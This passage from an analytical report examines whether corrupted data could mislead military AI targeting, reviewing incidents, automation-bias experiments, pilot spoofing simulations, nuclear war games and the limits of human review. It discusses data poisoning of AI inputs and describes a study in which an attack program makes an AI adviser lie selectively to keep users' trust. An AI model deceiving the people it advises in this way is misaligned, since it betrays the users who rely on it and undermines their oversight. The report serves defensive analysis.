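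As of early December 2026, there is no public case of corrupted network data misleading a military AI, in Ukraine, in the Iran war or anywhere else. To establish one, investigators would have to show that someone altered data without authority, that an AI used the altered data, and that its output changed as a result. The reports on Glaz/Groza support only the first point.

The strike on the school in Minab comes closer in one respect, since it involved an outdated record and, according to the preliminary assessment, an AI-generated target list. But nothing published suggests that anyone tampered with the record. An article in Lawfare on AI and targeting blames such errors on how the Pentagon selects targets, not on the use of AI. An outsider would have trouble detecting tampering in a case like this, because a record that an intruder has altered looks much like one that nobody has updated.

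Studies of attacks on military AI therefore have to rely largely on expectations. The Atlantic Council, for example, used expert interviews, a closed workshop and scenario exercises to examine how adversaries might counter NATO's AI. These methods are a sensible way to prepare for a new threat, but they do not provide evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

### Why the absence is weak evidence

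A successful attack of this kind could be hard to recognise, because the system would keep working and the resulting bad decision could look like an ordinary military mistake. Ahmad and colleagues warn that command systems modelled on ordinary business software often have no built-in intrusion detection. Without it, their owners may not notice an intruder at the time or recognise later that the system was compromised.

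Stuxnet, a covert attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how long such an attack can stay hidden. One version of the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it interfered with the centrifuges, so the operators saw nothing wrong. Somebody submitted a copy of that version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but researchers did not publicly identify it until 2013. Natanz was not a military command network and no AI was involved, but the attack is relevant here because it showed operators false data.

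Even those who know about an attack may keep quiet. A victim does not want to tell the enemy that the attack worked, and an attacker who wants to use the method again will not announce it. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses how the United States might secretly poison data to make an adversary's AI less reliable, while defending against the same thing. Newspapers took four years to report even the hacking of cameras in Crimea, a much less sensitive matter, in that much detail.

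The absence of public reports is stronger evidence that no such attack has happened if an attack would probably have become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one has happened, and that an attack would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 47%. If an attack would have had an 80% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but 10% seems more realistic than 80% for an attack by a careful intelligence service.

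The lack of public reports is better evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. If there had been twenty independent attacks, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be only about 12%. Ukrainian and Russian hackers also publicise much of what they do, and they mostly boast of stealing documents, spying undetected and defacing screens. Carefully falsified records may in fact be uncommon so far. Falsifying them requires more knowledge of the victim's system than theft does, the effect is uncertain, and an attacker who is discovered can lose a good source of intelligence.

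The same reasoning makes it risky to compare the number of known cases of each kind. Operators notice when a link is blocked. They learn of eavesdropping when troops capture a laptop or the eavesdroppers talk about it. They discover falsified data mainly when the attacker is clumsy or wants the attack to be known.

### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco argue that data corruption could become a military strategy because armed forces have adopted AI so widely. Their examples include American, Russian, Chinese and Israeli systems that guide work from logistics to cyber operations, and Iran's reported use of commercial AI models to find and target American bases. They also warn that the consequences for civilians who use data could be profound.

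The argument depends on AI changing what an intruder can gain. In 2009 a falsified drone video would have misled only the people watching that screen. A false record in a store that feeds a targeting system might affect the ranking of targets for a whole headquarters, and fewer people would look at the original. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported a similar concern raised at a Washington hearing in September. If more decisions depend on the data and fewer people check it, corrupting it becomes more attractive relative to eavesdropping.

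Several attackers in the recorded incidents had access that might have let them alter data, but their known changes were mostly crude.

| Incident | Access | Known change to data |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video in Iraq, discovered 2008 | Reception only | None |
| Viasat, 2022 | Management commands to modems | Modem memory overwritten |
| Infamous Chisel, 2023 | Full control of infected devices | None to military records |
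| Russian drone firmware, 2025 | Distribution servers | Fake messages on terminals |
| Russian drone monitoring, 2026 | Soldiers' accounts | None |
| Glaz/Groza, 2026 | Map data | Flags and slogans on the map |
| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Internal update server | Malicious software added |

The recorded incidents show that enemies can get into military communications and command software, and that in most cases they have preferred to steal, watch or disrupt. The incidents do not show a strategy of corrupting data to mislead AI, but most involved systems in which people, not AI, did most of the interpreting. Maven's large user base is recent, and past attackers had much less reason to target AI than future ones will.

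According to the Brennan Center, Maven searches data from data brokers and social media as well as from military sensors. An enemy who cannot break into a classified network might try to plant false data with a company that sells phone locations. The false data would also reach the company's other customers, such as researchers and emergency planners. Civilians whose phones appear in the wrong place could face a greater danger if an army took those locations as evidence of who was at a target.

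Defenders also have a reason to falsify civilian data. If Iran can use public information and commercial AI to look for American bases, the United States might be tempted to fill the public record with false bases, which anyone else who searched would also find. A study of data poisoning by INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, covers civil systems and critical infrastructure as well as military systems.

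The law of war permits ruses, including decoys and misinformation that mislead enemy forces. Its protection of civilian data is less settled. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data do not count as an "object", so the ban on attacking civilian objects does not cover them. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees about essential civilian data. Under the majority view, an army that falsified a commercial ship-tracking feed to fool an enemy's AI might not break that ban, even though merchant ships used the same feed, unless it could expect the false positions to cause injury or physical damage.

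## Experiments and war games on how people act when data may be false

When a person makes the final decision to fire, a false record does most of its harm only if that person acts on it. But an officer who knows that someone has broken into the network may make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting its advice despite good evidence for it.

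### Two opposite errors

Trusting false data and rejecting correct data have both killed people, even when nobody had attacked the data. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after automated tracking and identification failed. The crews had the final say on firing but trusted the false signals. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

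Suspicion can do harm even when few records are false. In this invented example, an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them based on false records, and the staff learn of the breach but cannot tell which 20 are affected.

| Response of the staff | Sound advice followed | Sound advice rejected | False advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Reject half at random | 490 | 490 | 10 |
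| Switch the AI off | 0 | 980 | 0 |

Whether the staff reject half the advice or all of it, they lose 49 sound recommendations for each false one they avoid. Rejecting advice is worthwhile only if following a false recommendation does at least 49 times as much harm as following a sound one does good. It may well be worthwhile when the AI recommends firing on an aircraft that could be friendly, but is unlikely to be when the AI recommends a route for fuel trucks.

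A believable claim of a breach could have the same effect as falsifying data. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, then in charge of the US Air Force's cyber policy, as saying that if an adversary can inject uncertainty into any part of the process, "we're kind of dead in the water". Cruz and colleagues list a "trust deficit" among the ways an AI aid for missile defence could fail.

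### Advice on whose aircraft it is

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer.

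Participants with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were predicted to switch most often after AI advice, at a rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this peak to the overconfidence of beginners. The 16% figure is based on few people, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI knowledge and experience.

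Some participants who switched were correcting a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds, wrong AI advice led the cadets to switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores.

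The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that officers may adjust their reliance on a system if someone tells them how reliable it now is, which would help a force that discovers a breach.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44% and 45%. These are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and they seem to include people who kept a first answer that was already right, so they are a poor measure of how often people distrust a reliable AI.

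Military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but the civilians took the test in 2022, when AI was much less familiar. The test also differs from a corrupted network because the picture of the aircraft was always genuine. The comparison leaves out the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice.

### Pilots and teams under attack

In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) had 30 airline pilots fly in a simulator while false data was fed to three safety systems. When the collision-warning system kept telling them to avoid aircraft that did not exist, 26 switched it to a lower setting, on average after four or five false instructions. Eleven of them later put it on standby. Twelve pilots switched off the terrain alarm after false warnings, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight. For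 these pilots, the attack removed a protection against real crashes without disabling any equipment.

A false landing signal guided the pilots towards a point too far along the runway. Visual cues, such as the lights beside the runway, helped them detect it, and 26 pilots broke off the approach, typically about a minute before touchdown. Eight of them realised that only the vertical guidance was false and kept using the rest of the landing system. Eleven could not identify the fault and switched to another system.

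Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, gave false GPS data to 30 student pilots. The students took 46.7 seconds to respond on average, long enough for a jet flying at 250 metres per second to cover almost 12 km. The most experienced group took 42 seconds and the beginners 52. All the students at first blamed a failed instrument. One display still showed the aircraft's true position because the researchers could not falsify it, so pilots could discover the deviation by comparing screens. Experienced pilots were more likely to use the radio when unsure. The groups were small, and the researchers left out the alarms and air traffic controllers that might help a real pilot.

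An attacker who controls an AI adviser can also limit its false answers to preserve trust. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with such an adviser. For the first ten rounds, the adviser answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. For the next fifteen, an attack program decided when it should give a false answer, based on a prediction of how the team's trust would change. The false answer matched that of the team's most accurate player whenever that player was wrong. The attack harmed the teams' results, even though they trusted the adviser less as they discovered its errors.

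Those students learned the correct answer after every round. A headquarters may wait days to find out whether the AI identified a target correctly, so its trust in the AI might fall more slowly. Once errors become visible, trust can fall quickly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found that an automated aid's failures changed operators' trust more than its successes did.

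### War games on a vulnerable nuclear command

If leaders learn that an enemy can break into their nuclear command network, they might strike before they lose control of their weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this possibility in war games with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The game began with a limited crisis and moved on to an invasion.

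The organisers varied which side's nuclear command network was vulnerable to a cyberattack. Such an attack would probably succeed, and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period.

| Vulnerable network | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the limited crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% |
| The team's own | 28% | 0% |
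| Both | 38% | 11% |
| The enemy's | 41% | 21% |

Knowing they were vulnerable did not push teams to strike first. Many players said it restrained them, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. Teams were more aggressive when they could attack the enemy's network. But at most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 11% and 21% could easily be due to chance.

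Vulnerability did affect who would control the weapons. Some teams authorized lower-level commanders in advance to launch, or planned to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack on the leadership could not prevent retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy had attacked only the command network. These measures make an accidental launch more likely, because national leaders might have no chance to stop a local commander or a program from acting on a false warning.

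The 2023 games dealt with losing the ability to launch, not with false data, so players never had to judge whether a warning was genuine. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that cyberattacks that exploit trust in data are the most likely to cause escalation. The restraint in the games does not contradict this, because a leader who doubts that the weapons will launch has a reason to wait, while one whose screen shows incoming missiles may feel pressure to fire.

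### From volunteers to combat

The exact rates in these experiments probably do not carry over to combat, and they could be too high or too low. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people show more automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate. In the aircraft test, the advice was wrong half the time. An officer whose system has been right in 98 of 100 cases may check it less carefully than the cadets did, so 8.3% may be too low.

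Smith and colleagues had told their pilots that the study concerned cyberattacks, which may have made them more distrustful in the simulator than they would be in the air. Still, for each attack, at least 27 of the 30 said they would have done the same in a real aircraft. Durieux and colleagues saw some students take risks that would have been serious hazards in a real flight.

More than half of the war-game players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16% were nuclear experts. They played for about three hours, with no live opponent and no lives at stake. The games are therefore better evidence of which options a real cabinet might consider than of how often it would choose them. The two kinds of error also occur in real operations, as the Patriot and Vincennes cases show.

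### What a human reviewer can check

Human review works best when an AI draws a bad conclusion from good data, because the reviewer can check the conclusion against the data. It works much less well when the data are false. If an intruder has changed an aircraft's position in the shared data store, the map, the track's history and the written summary may all agree with the AI's recommendation. Reading them carefully would only make the officer more confident in the recommendation, just as false reports that agree with one another pass a residual test.

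An officer also has nothing to review if an intruder deletes a hostile track, because the AI then makes no recommendation about it. The aircraft test did not measure such errors of omission.

A reviewer can compare a recommendation with an independent report. Suppose the staff in the invented example check all 1,000 recommendations with a source outside the network, for example by calling the radar crew. The source contradicts 90% of the false recommendations and wrongly contradicts 5% of the sound ones. The staff would reject 18 false recommendations and 49 sound ones, or fewer than three sound ones for each false one.

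There may be enough time for such checks. Maven reportedly helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If each check took ten minutes, five officers working twelve-hour shifts could check a day's targets. The radar crews and drone operators who had to answer their questions might be harder to spare, and some targets would move away within ten minutes.

Extra time helps much less without an independent source, because the officer would spend it rereading the same records. In Horowitz and Kahn's test, participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the result does not isolate the effect of haste.

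Displaying provenance beside a recommendation could show an officer that three apparently separate reports had all passed through one gateway. It could also limit the loss of trust after a breach. The eight pilots who identified the false part of the landing signal kept using the rest, and a staff that knows which gateway an intruder reached could likewise set aside only the reports that passed through it. But Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow.

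People can act on suspicion more easily when they have rehearsed a fallback. The pilots could abandon a landing system because they had practised other ways to land. In Army trials, some soldiers kept voice radio and whiteboards as a backup. Staff who have practised with these can switch off a suspect feed and continue working, while those who have not may keep using it because they have no alternative. Of Smith's pilots, 93% thought simulator training for such attacks could be valuable, although they gave this opinion to the experimenter in person. Staff could also rehearse a false alarm, including what evidence they would need before switching the AI back on.
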